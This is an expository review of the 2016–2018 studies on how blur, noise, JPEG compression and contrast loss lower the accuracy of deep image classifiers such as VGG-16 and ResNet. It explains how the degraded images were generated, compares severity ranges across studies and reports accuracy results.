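# How Image Degradation Affects Deep Network Accuracy: The Studies of 2016 to 2018 Before ImageNet-C

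## The question and the networks that were tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to the best-fitting category in a fixed list. Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, and by 2016 they rivalled people, at least on good photographs. They were much less accurate on blurred or noisy ones. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a picture of a cat. The network VGG-16 correctly labels the original "Persian cat". After a slight Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, the network labels the picture "toy poodle". Adding random noise instead changes the label to "chow-chow", another dog breed. JPEG compression and lower contrast do not change the original label.

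Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups used thousands of photographs to measure how much accuracy networks lose when blur, noise, compression or low contrast degrades the images. They also measured whether training on degraded images restores that accuracy. The harder question was whether such training also helps against a kind of degradation that was not in the training data.

In these papers, the terms "distortion", "corruption" and "degradation" mean much the same thing, a change that lowers image quality but isn't designed to fool any classifier. Severity is the strength of a degradation, set by a parameter such as the width of the blur. A clean image is an unaltered image from the original dataset.

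### From pixels to a label

A classifier of this kind receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for a colour picture, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, or neurons, and each unit computes

f(x) = φ(w·x + b)

where x is the unit's input, w a list of weights, b a constant called the bias, and φ a nonlinear function. In most networks of the period φ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without some such function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer can.

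A unit connected to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 150,000 weights. Convolutional layers need far fewer because each unit takes input only from a small patch, its receptive field, and units at different positions share the same weights. In effect, the layer slides a small filter over the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. Filters in the early layers mostly detect edges, colours and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns. Between convolutional layers, many networks apply max pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each window of two by two or three by three positions, so that units in later layers cover more of the image.

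The last layers are usually fully connected, with every unit reading the whole output of the layer below. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's answer is the category with the highest probability. The network always gives an answer, even for a picture of pure noise, because its list of categories has no entry for "cannot tell".

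Training sets the network's weights. The network processes a batch of labelled images, a loss function measures how far its probabilities are from the correct labels, and the backpropagation algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the step size, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Because training fits the weights to the training photographs, what those photographs look like matters a good deal.

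Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on new images, which may be degraded. The learning rate is usually lower, and a few epochs can be enough. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared fine-tuning with training from scratch. With a small network for handwritten digits, they trained from scratch for 20 epochs and fine-tuned for 15 epochs at a hundredth of the learning rate. In some runs they changed only the first few layers and froze the rest, because they reasoned that blur and noise disturb edges and textures more than meaning. For a large network, fine-tuning was the only practical option, because they had drawn only 50,000 training photographs. A network trained from scratch on so few would have overfitted, learning those particular pictures and failing on new ones.

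### ImageNet, its 16-category version and the networks

Most of the studies used images from the 2012 ImageNet competition dataset. It has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per category, which researchers use for testing. The categories are narrow, and more than a hundred of them are dog breeds. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another lowers a network's accuracy as much as mistaking a cat for a poodle.

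Researchers score the answers in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy accepts the correct label anywhere among the first five guesses, which is fairer to a network when a photograph shows several objects but is labeled only with the dominant one. The version of AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues used scored 57.1% top-1 and 79.9% top-5 on clean images, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

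Human volunteers need about a minute per image to choose among ImageNet's thousand narrow categories, so Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, used only ten breeds of dog. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, built a more general set called 16-class-ImageNet. It groups a subset of the ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). The grouping relies on WordNet, a lexical database in which a German shepherd is a kind of dog. To test an ordinary ImageNet network, the researchers added up its probabilities over all the labels in each everyday category and took the category with the largest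 sum as its answer. Their pool held 213,555 images after they removed those that were greyscale, small, or unusually bright or dark. Random guessing scores 6.25% on this task and 0.1% top-1 on the full thousand categories, so an accuracy of 10% is close to chance on 16-class-ImageNet but well above it on the full set.

Four families of network turn up again and again, all of them designed between 2012 and 2015 and all now of historical interest:

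- AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and about 61 million parameters (weights and biases). The copy that Dodge and Karam tested in 2016 goes by the name Caffe Reference Model.
- VGG-16 follows a similar plan with 13 convolutional layers and 138 million parameters. VGG-19 is three layers deeper.
- GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes side by side within a layer and fuses the results. It needs only about 7 million parameters. Inception v3 is a successor.
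- ResNet has shortcut connections that carry a signal past a group of layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 take their names from their number of layers.

ResNet made the question more pressing. Dodge and Karam noted in 2017 that its top-5 error on ImageNet had fallen to 3.57%, compared with a reported 5.1% for humans. It was easy to claim from those two numbers that machines now saw better than people, but both came from clean photographs.

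### Why the photographs were too good

ImageNet's pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) points out that people who take several shots of the same object tend to upload the good one. The shaky and out-of-focus attempts therefore reach neither the training set nor the validation images used for testing, which come from the same pool. A high ImageNet score thus measured accuracy only on photographs of similar quality, and the standard test could not reveal whether a network failed on worse ones.

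Cameras in practical use produce degraded images. In 2016, Dodge and Karam were concerned with surveillance and mobile phones. Vasiljevic and colleagues add robots and other devices that take pictures automatically, with nobody there to notice a failed shot. Motion blur is common in phone pictures, and Zhou and Cheung had earlier worked on diagnosing melanoma from such pictures, where a wrong label can harm the patient. Transmission can also damage images. Dodge and Karam pointed out in 2017 that a lost data packet can leave a hole in the image, which mattered because image recognition was becoming a cloud service. Compression is slightly different because people apply it on purpose, and an operator can save storage if the network stays accurate on strongly compressed images.

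A drop in accuracy on degraded images could have several causes, each calling for a different remedy. Vasiljevic and colleagues consider three for blur. The blurred image may no longer contain the information needed to tell the categories apart, in which case nothing will help. The architecture may be unable to use the information that remains. Or the network may have been trained without blurred examples. Fine-tuning can help distinguish these causes. If the same architecture recovers after a few epochs of training on blurred images, neither the architecture nor a loss of information was the obstacle. Dodge and Karam's 2017 study used human observers as another check on whether the information remained. If people can still recognise a dog that the network misclassifies, the image still contains enough information to identify it.

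### Degradation and adversarial perturbation

Adversarial perturbations are a better-known weakness of the same networks. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to see can make a network misclassify an image. An algorithm uses knowledge of the network to search for a small change δ to an image x that makes the network's answer for x + δ wrong. Degradations such as blur and noise depend on the image, the severity and sometimes a random draw, but not on the network. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, a 2021 paper on how to choose test degradations, similarly defines common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that preserve its meaning and that nobody has crafted to fool a network.

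Adversarial changes and ordinary degradation also differ in size. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, describe their noise as comparatively large but purely random, whereas an adversarial change is minimal and exact. An adversarial test looks for the worst case near a given image, while a degradation test estimates how often a network will be wrong on pictures with a given kind of damage, which is nearer to what the buyer of a surveillance system would want to know. Dodge and Karam argued in 2016 that carefully chosen noise is unlikely in practice and that ordinary faults are much more likely. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, observe that "robustness" had often come to mean only adversarial robustness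 in work on vision. Speech researchers had instead concentrated on street noise and background chatter.

Ordinary image degradation and adversarial attacks overlap in some cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work from 2017 in which Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran deliberately used impulse noise, a scatter of extreme pixel values, to make Google's commercial image-recognition service fail. Dodge and Karam noticed in 2017 that under heavy blur or noise, networks without fine-tuning put most images into one or two categories. They likened this to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that misleads a network on almost any image. The similarity is only in the effect, since Dodge and Karam did not use the networks to produce the blur.

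### Forerunners and chronology

An earlier paper by Basu, Karki and colleagues (2015), *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets*, addressed the question indirectly. It introduced n-MNIST, three damaged versions of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits: one with Gaussian noise, one with motion blur, and one with both noise and reduced contrast. A deep belief network, an older design that learns layer by layer, misclassified 1.86% of the clean digits, 3.66% of the blurred ones and 69.68% of the noisy ones. The noise figure is somewhat suspect because it jumped between 32% and 91% as the width of the layers changed, which looks more like unstable training than a steady effect of noise. Condensing each image before passing it to the network cut the error on noisy digits to 9.93%.

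In *Quality labeled faces in the wild (QLFW)*, Karam and Zhu (2015) did the same for faces, using blur, noise, contrast change and two kinds of compression. They did not test any recognition models on the dataset. A year later, Karam and Dodge applied the same five types of degradation to ImageNet.

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, cut photographs down step by step to find the smallest crops that people could still name. Human recognition collapsed below that size, and the computer models of the time could not match people on the minimal crops. A later reply, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the search but used a network's performance to choose the crops. The network's recognition collapsed just as abruptly on those crops. Much of the apparent difference had come from the choice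 of test images, which can distort any comparison of people with machines.

None of these had tested deep networks on whole natural photographs across several types and severities of damage. Dodge and Karam claimed in 2016 to be the first to do that on a large scale, and the main studies begin with their paper. The months given below are when each paper was first posted publicly.

| Date | Study | Images | Networks | Degradations |
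|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Dodge and Karam | 10,000 ImageNet validation images | Caffe Reference (AlexNet), VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16, GoogLeNet | Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, contrast, JPEG, JPEG2000 |
| November 2016 | Vasiljevic and colleagues | ImageNet | VGG-16, with ResNet as a supplement | Defocus, motion, camera-shake and Gaussian blur |
| January 2017 | Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour images), ImageNet | LeNet-5, CIFAR10-quick, AlexNet | Motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, all three combined |
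| May 2017 | Dodge and Karam | Ten dog breeds from ImageNet | VGG-16, Inception v3, ResNet-50 | Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise |
| June 2017 | Geirhos and colleagues | 16 everyday categories from ImageNet | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 | Greyscale, contrast, uniform noise, eidolon (a scrambling of local structure) |
| July 2018 | Hendrycks and Dietterich | ImageNet validation set | AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and others | ImageNet-C: 15 types at five severities |
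| August 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues | 16-class-ImageNet | GoogLeNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152; ResNet-50 trained from scratch | Twelve types, plus salt-and-pepper noise in the training experiments |

*Enhancing the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks on Quality Degraded Datasets* (2017), one of the smaller studies, covers three types of noise and JPEG compression, and tries common denoising methods as a remedy.

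ImageNet-C first appeared in July 2018, a month before the larger of the two papers by Geirhos and colleagues, so that paper cannot count among the published work behind the benchmark. Their smaller study, from June 2017, came early enough, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite it. Readers now mostly know ImageNet-C from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which replaced the 2018 paper in March 2019 and can make the benchmark seem newer than it is.

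## How the degraded images were made

In all of these studies, the researchers degraded clean photographs with a program, so each test image kept its known label and they could choose the exact severity. In the formulas below, x is the clean image, y is the degraded one, and x(i,j) is the value of one colour channel at row i and column j. Ordinary 8-bit images store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, although some of the studies rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

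### Noise

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value:

y(i,j) = x(i,j) + n(i,j), with n(i,j) drawn from N(0, σ²)

Gaussian noise adds random numbers to the pixel values, which makes the picture grainy, like a photograph taken in poor light. The numbers average zero, and about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation (σ) of zero, so a larger σ makes the noise more severe. Dodge and Karam (2016) drew a separate number for each colour channel of each pixel, which produces coloured speckles. In *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures*, Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested both this version and one that adds the same number to all three channels of a pixel, which produces grey grain.

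The standard deviation of noise, σ, is easy to confuse with its variance, σ². The caption to Dodge and Karam's picture of a Persian cat gives the noise as σ² = 50, or a standard deviation of about 7, which is weaker than any noise they tested. If they meant σ = 50, the noise in the picture is about seven times as strong.

Geirhos and colleagues used uniform noise instead. They drew the noise n for each pixel from the range −w to w, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than w. The standard deviation of this noise is w/√3.

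Salt-and-pepper noise replaces pixels and adds nothing to the rest:

y(i,j) = 0 or 1 with probability p, and x(i,j) otherwise

Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 10% turns one pixel in ten black or white and leaves the rest unchanged. Roy and colleagues raised p as high as 100%, which replaces every pixel.

### Blur

The weights that a blur uses to average neighbouring pixels form a small grid called the kernel, k, and the operation is a convolution:

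y(i,j) = Σ_u Σ_v k(u,v) · x(i−u, j−v), with Σ k(u,v) = 1

Because the weights sum to one, the overall brightness stays the same. The shape of the kernel determines the kind of blur:

- A Gaussian kernel has weights proportional to exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²), which fall off smoothly from the centre. It is a rough stand-in for several kinds of softness.
- A disk kernel has equal weights within a radius r and zero outside. It imitates defocus, because a lens spreads an out-of-focus point of light into an image of its own aperture.
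- A line kernel has equal weights along a strip one pixel wide. It imitates an object moving steadily while the shutter is open.
- A random-path kernel follows an irregular track, as when a hand shakes. Vasiljevic and colleagues drew smooth curves through six random control points on a grid of 15 by 15 and varied the intensity along each curve. Zhou and colleagues used a random walk that moves one pixel at a time.

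A disk kernel's radius and a Gaussian kernel's σ measure blur on different scales. Along any one axis, the weights of a disk of radius r have a standard deviation of r/2, so a disk of radius 8 spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = 4. The results of Vasiljevic and colleagues are consistent with this. At their usual image scale, VGG-16 reached 60.97% top-5 accuracy with the disk and 62.38% with the Gaussian. Comparing a radius of 8 with a σ of 8 would misleadingly make Gaussian blur seem far more harmful.

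Two Gaussian kernels with the same stated σ can still differ if their tails are cut off at different points. Dodge and Karam cut theirs off two standard deviations from the center, which makes the kernel's actual standard deviation roughly 12% smaller than the stated σ. Geirhos and colleagues cut theirs off at four standard deviations. Roy and colleagues chose the window size first, from 3 to 51 pixels, and calculated σ from it as 0.3 · ((size − 1) · 0.5 − 1) + 0.8, which gives values from 0.8 to 8.

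### Opposite effects on fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine textures such as fur. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, chose noise and blur for their experiments because noise adds high-frequency content and blur removes it.

For blur the effect follows from a standard result: convolving an image with a kernel multiplies each frequency in the image by the kernel's own response at that frequency. For a Gaussian kernel the response is

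K(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 2, a pattern that repeats every 40 pixels keeps 95% of its amplitude, and a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels keeps less than 1%. A line kernel removes detail only along the direction of motion, so a horizontal smear leaves horizontal edges sharp.

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same average power at every spatial frequency f, while the amplitude of a photograph falls roughly in proportion to 1/f. Noise therefore hides fine texture first, because the image is weakest at high frequencies. Blur also makes fine detail hard to use, but it does so by reducing high-frequency content, whereas noise adds to it.

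When a program applies both blur and noise, the order matters because blurring averages away noise already in the image. A blur disk with a radius of 4 pixels covers about 50 pixels, and averaging them cuts the standard deviation of independent noise by a factor of about seven. Noise added after the blur keeps its full strength, as in a camera, where light passes through the lens before reaching the sensor. Zhou and colleagues combined motion blur, defocus blur and noise in every image of their ImageNet test, but they do not state the order.

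### JPEG and JPEG2000

JPEG compression throws away detail in a controlled way. As *JPEG Image Compression using the Discrete Cosine Transform* (2019) describes, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from every value, and converts each block into 64 coefficients F(u,v), one for each of 64 wave patterns. It then divides each coefficient by a step size Q(u,v) and rounds. The decoder multiplies back:

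L(u,v) = round(F(u,v) / Q(u,v))

F′(u,v) = L(u,v) × Q(u,v)

The rounding is what loses information. A coefficient smaller than half its step becomes zero, and the corresponding pattern vanishes from the block.

A quality parameter q scales the steps. *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) sets out the common convention, which starts from a fixed table T:

Q(u,v) = ⌊(S · T(u,v) + 50) / 100⌋

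S = 5000/q if q < 50, and S = 200 − 2q otherwise

In JPEG's standard table for brightness, T is 16 at the lowest frequency and 99 at the highest. At quality 50, these values are the quantization steps, so a highest-frequency coefficient of 100 rounds to 99. At quality 20, the step for that coefficient grows to 248, so it rounds to zero.

Dodge and Karam's 2016 test went from quality 20 down to 2, because their first trials had found no significant loss of accuracy between 100 and 20. At quality 2, the formula makes every step at least 250, and *Metaheuristic-based Energy-aware Image Compression for Mobile App Development* (2022) gives 255 as the largest step the table allows. The lowest-frequency coefficient is eight times the block's average brightness (after the subtraction of 128), so with a step of 255 the average can take only about nine values, 32 grey levels apart. The picture becomes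 a grid of nearly flat squares.

Few real photographs are compressed as heavily as those in Dodge and Karam's JPEG test. *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (2018) excludes quality factors below 50 on the grounds that such images are extremely rare. The test is therefore more informative about how far an operator could compress images than about the files people normally send.

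JPEG2000 is a later format that does not use the 8-by-8 blocks. For this format Dodge and Karam set the severity by its result, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how far the degraded image departs from the clean one:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and lower values mean more damage. A target PSNR produces the same MSE in every photograph, whereas the error from a given JPEG quality setting varies because a picture of leaves has more fine detail to lose than one of clear sky.

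### Contrast, and mixtures under a single name

To reduce contrast, a program blends the picture with plain grey:

y(i,j) = c · x(i,j) + (1 − c) · g

Here c is the remaining contrast and g is the grey value. The image is unchanged at c = 1 and uniformly grey at c = 0. Dodge and Karam varied c in steps of 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues set g to the middle of the scale and reduced contrast to as little as 1%, where an 8-bit file can hold at most four neighbouring shades of grey.

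They also found a second, unintended degradation in their contrast test. They had first saved the images as JPEG files, to match ImageNet's format. When they saved them as lossless PNG files instead, the networks did better on average, and so did human observers, by 2.68 percentage points. JPEG's rounding probably explains this. At 3% contrast, a JPEG coefficient of 100 shrinks to 3, which rounds to zero if the rounding step is larger than 6. They found no noteworthy difference between the formats for noise, and used PNG in their later experiments.

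Their noise test deliberately combines noise with other changes to the image. Before adding uniform noise, they converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, which confines all values to between 0.35 and 0.65. They could then add noise up to w = 0.35 without clipping any values to 0 or 1. At w = 0.6, 17.2% of pixels needed clipping, and at w = 0.9, 44.4% did. They prepared the salt-and-pepper images in the same way to make the two types of noise comparable.

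This preparation makes the noise more harmful than it would be at full contrast. Noise with w = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, but the picture underneath has only 30% of its contrast, so the noise is as strong relative to the picture as a standard deviation of 49 would be at full contrast. The images in the zero-noise condition are also degraded, because they have the same reduced contrast. In the 2017 version of these experiments, by Geirhos and colleagues, AlexNet classified about 84% of full-contrast greyscale images correctly, but only 70% of the images in the noise test before any noise was added.

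The 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues also includes changes that ordinary camera faults would not produce. They matter for comparing human and machine vision but have little bearing on a surveillance camera. High-pass filtering subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds back the average grey, leaving only fine detail. Phase noise treats the image as a sum of wave patterns and shifts each one sideways by a random angle of up to 180 degrees. Power equalisation gives these patterns the same average amplitudes in every image. The eidolon scrambling has a strength setting, called the reach, that runs from 1 to 128. The remaining changes are greyscale conversion, inverted colours and rotation.

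### How severe was severe?

The main ranges are below. Blur parameters are in pixels.

| Study | Noise | Blur | Compression and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, 2016 | Gaussian, σ 10–100 | Gaussian, σ 1–9 | JPEG quality 20–2; JPEG2000 at 40–20 dB; grey blend 0–1 |
| Vasiljevic and colleagues | – | Disk, radius 2–8; line, length 4 and 8; camera shake, kernels of 17 × 17; Gaussian, σ 4 and 8 | – |
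| Zhou and colleagues | Gaussian, σ 0–4 | Disk, radius 0–4; random walk, size 0–4 | – |
| Dodge and Karam, 2017, networks only | Gaussian, σ 0–100 | Gaussian, σ 0–10 | – |
| Dodge and Karam, 2017, human study | Gaussian, σ 40–200 | Gaussian, σ 2–10 | – |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Uniform, w 0–0.9; salt-and-pepper, p 0–95% | Gaussian, σ 0–40 | Contrast 100–1% |
| Roy and colleagues | Gaussian, grey and coloured; salt-and-pepper, density 0–1 | Gaussian, σ 0.8–8; horizontal line, length 1–31 | JPEG quality 30–0 |

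The noise ranges differ most. For Gaussian noise the mean squared error is simply σ², if one ignores clipping, so the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255/σ):

| Noise σ | PSNR | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 dB | Strongest noise in Zhou and colleagues |
| 10 | 28 dB | Weakest noise in Dodge and Karam, 2016 |
| 40 | 16 dB | Weakest noise in Dodge and Karam's human study |
| 100 | 8 dB | Strongest noise in Dodge and Karam, 2016 |
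| 200 | 2 dB | Strongest noise in Dodge and Karam's human study |

The strongest noise that Zhou and colleagues used has less than half the standard deviation of the weakest in Dodge and Karam's 2016 study. A network could therefore handle all of Zhou and colleagues' noise and count as robust, yet fail at Dodge and Karam's first level. Dodge and Karam raised the range for their human study because people in preliminary tests were still highly accurate at σ = 100. The weakest noise in the human study was ten times as strong as the strongest in Zhou and colleagues' paper.

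At the top of the range, the conversion from σ to PSNR is only nominal. A mid-grey pixel can change by only about 128 levels before it reaches black or white. With σ = 200, more than half of such pixels reach one of those limits, and the true PSNR in a mid-grey area is closer to 8 dB than to the nominal 2 dB. Doubling σ from 100 to 200 therefore adds less damage than it would without these limits.

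Dodge and Karam concluded in 2016 that networks tolerate compression much better than noise. But the PSNR of their JPEG2000 images ranged from 40 to 20 dB and that of their noisy images from 28 to 8 dB, so most of the noise levels were harsher than the worst JPEG2000 level. At least part of the difference they found comes from the ranges they chose.

PSNR is a fair guide to difficulty within a single type of noise, where only σ varies, but a poor one across different kinds of damage. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured it for degradations in the style of ImageNet-C, whose severity levels run from 1 to 5. Gaussian noise went from 22.3 dB at level 1 to 10.6 dB at level 5. JPEG was still at 24.4 dB at level 5, so by this measure its harshest setting did less damage than the mildest noise. Reduced contrast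 measured 16.9 dB at level 1, although it leaves every outline in place. Becker and colleagues therefore treat PSNR as a description of how much the pixels changed, not as a prediction of how a network will do.

### Resizing changes the blur

A blur radius in pixels is hard to interpret without the size of the image. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and networks such as VGG-16 take as input a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from a resized version. If a program blurs the original image and then shrinks it, the blur radius shrinks too.

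Vasiljevic and colleagues handled this carefully. They first resized every photograph so that its shorter side was 384 pixels, then blurred it, and then resized it again to the scale at which they ran the network. A disk of radius 8 thus has these radii at the network's input:

8 × 256/384 = 5.3 pixels at scale 256

8 × 512/384 = 10.7 pixels at scale 512

On the same blurred photographs, VGG-16 reached a top-5 accuracy of 60.97% at scale 256 and 22.52% at scale 512. On sharp images its accuracy was almost the same at both scales, 90.88% and 90.76%, so the larger scale was not harder in itself. How much the blur reduced accuracy therefore depended heavily on a resizing step that a reader could easily overlook.

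A disk of radius 4 at scale 512 and one of radius 8 at scale 256 both have a radius of 5.3 pixels at the network's input. Accuracy was 66.86% with the first and 60.97% with the second, a difference of less than six points. The blur radius at the input therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the difference between the scales, since the objects are also larger at scale 512. At scale 128, the radius 8 disk shrinks to 2.7 pixels, but accuracy was only 53.34%. Even sharp images reached just 76.07% at that scale, probably because the objects were smaller than any the network had seen in training.

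The other groups used different procedures. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam resized and cropped the images before degrading them, so the network received the full nominal blur. Roy and colleagues degraded the images before resizing them, which weakens the blur in any photograph larger than the network's input. This order can also weaken noise. For example, halving an image's width and height by averaging groups of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, a gain of 6 dB. In their 2016 paper, Dodge and Karam do not state the image size at which they applied the blur, so readers cannot confidently convert their σ of 1 to 9 into pixels at the network's input.

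### What synthetic degradation leaves out

All the blur described so far is uniform across the picture, but real blur often varies. When a camera focuses on a face, the background blurs according to its distance, and when a camera rotates, the edges of the frame smear more than the centre. Vasiljevic and colleagues acknowledged both cases but used uniform blur because it is easier to analyse. Their results may not apply to a photograph with a blurred subject and a sharp background, where the background could mislead the network.

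The programs also added blur and noise at the wrong stage, to finished photographs. In a real camera, blur occurs while the sensor collects light and noise arises in the sensor itself, before the camera's software reduces noise, sharpens edges, adjusts tones and compresses the file. Smoothing spreads the noise over neighbouring pixels, so its values are no longer independent from one pixel to the next. Real noise also tends to appear in dark photographs, whereas the studies added it to well-lit ones.

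Becker and colleagues distinguish three sources of blur. Defocus depends on the aperture and distance, motion blur on movement and shutter time, and smoothing by the camera's software on an algorithm that often treats the whole frame the same way. The results can look similar, but a system that copes with synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail on real defocus or motion blur. In their tests of an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, simulated camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the usual synthetic degradations did not reproduce well.

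## How much accuracy networks trained on clean images lost

In their 2016 study, Dodge and Karam randomly selected ten validation images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and tested four pretrained networks on them without changing any weights. They applied one type of degradation at a time, at nine to eleven severities each, which produced about 50 versions of each image and about half a million predictions per network. With 10,000 images in each condition, random sampling rarely shifts an accuracy figure by more than one percentage point. They reported the results almost entirely as curves, so few exact figures are available.

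### Five degradations on the same photographs

All four networks lost a lot of accuracy at even moderate blur. Noise had a similar effect. At a standard deviation of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam thought people could still easily recognise the pictures. Compression did much less harm, and accuracy began to fall only below quality 10 for JPEG and below 30 dB for JPEG2000. Lower contrast also did little harm.

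The difference between noise and compression is less impressive given the 30 dB threshold, because even the mildest noise in the study, at a nominal 28 dB, was below it. JPEG2000 also reduced accuracy between 28 and 20 dB, the only range that both tests cover.

VGG-16 was the most accurate network for every degradation and severity. Under noise, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the Caffe Reference Model and VGG-CNN-S, which have only five convolutional layers each. Dodge and Karam suggested that the extra layers gave the deeper networks more capacity to learn features that noise does not affect. Four networks are too few to test this explanation, because they also differ in filter size, number of parameters and training. The Caffe model and GoogLeNet were trained on images with slight random colour changes, but they still lost accuracy.

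For a few photographs, the study also gives the probability that each network assigned to the correct label. This probability fell with every degradation, including compression and low contrast. A network can therefore still be correct while its margin over the next category shrinks, and an accuracy curve doesn't show this until the answer changes.

### Blur, one step at a time

Vasiljevic and colleagues published exact figures for blur. The table gives top-5 accuracy at scale 256, with blur sizes in pixels at scale 384.

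| Blur | VGG-16 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 92.89% |
| Disk, radius 2 | 88.06% | 90.40% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 81.48% | 85.20% |
| Disk, radius 6 | 72.69% | 77.07% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 60.97% | 66.14% |
| Horizontal line, length 4 | 89.11% | – |
| Horizontal line, length 8 | 83.32% | – |
| Vertical line, length 8 | 82.51% | – |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | – |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 62.38% | – |
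| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 17.39% | – |

Blurring images with a disk of radius 2 lowered VGG-16's accuracy by less than three points, but each further two-pixel increase in radius lowered it by more than the one before (6.6, 8.8 and then 11.7 points). The error rate had doubled by radius 4 and more than quadrupled by radius 8. Under the strongest Gaussian blur, accuracy fell to 17.39%. Shrinking those images to scale 128 raised it to 30.15%, but for every other blur in the test, accuracy was lower at scale 128 than at scale 256.

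Blur from straight-line motion did fairly little harm to accuracy at these lengths. A disk of radius 4, which is about as wide as a line of length 8 is long, lowered accuracy by just one or two points more, even though it spreads light in every direction instead of along one line. Camera shake, which follows irregular paths, lowered accuracy considerably more than either.

The ResNet in the table is labelled "ResNet-51" in the paper, a nonstandard name that probably means ResNet-50. It scored higher than VGG-16 at every blur radius, but whether it was also more robust depends on the measure. From sharp images to radius 8, ResNet lost fewer points than VGG-16 (26.8 against 29.9), but its error rate grew by a larger factor (4.8 against 4.3) because it started with fewer errors. The scoring procedures also differed slightly, since ResNet's score averages five crops of each picture and VGG-16's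 averages a denser grid.

Blur also made VGG-16 less certain. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the output probabilities:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one category, and it is highest when every category is equally likely. Average entropy was 1.18 on sharp images, 2.61 at radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to probability spread evenly over about 3, 14 and 45 categories.

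At radius 8, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct label, was 3.87, barely above the entropy. The two averages are equal for a network whose probabilities match how often it is right, so VGG-16 was often wrong on blurred pictures but, on average, hardly overconfident. A camera system could therefore reject a photograph when the network's confidence is low and request another.

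Blur did more damage when the task depended on exact outlines. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. A segmentation network built on VGG-16 scored 70.0% on sharp images, 50.0% at a blur radius of 4 and 23.1% at a radius of 8. When only pixels within four pixels of an object's edge were counted, the score dropped from 55.5% to 13.2%. Although mIoU and top-5 accuracy aren't interchangeable, the loss of two-thirds of the score in segmentation is clearly worse than the loss of one-third in classification.

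Zhou and colleagues used a milder mixture of motion blur, defocus blur and noise, each with a strength of at most 4. AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.9% to 53.1% and its top-5 error from 20.1% to 28.2%. Blur probably caused most of the increase, since even the strongest noise in the mixture was faint, with a PSNR of 36 dB.

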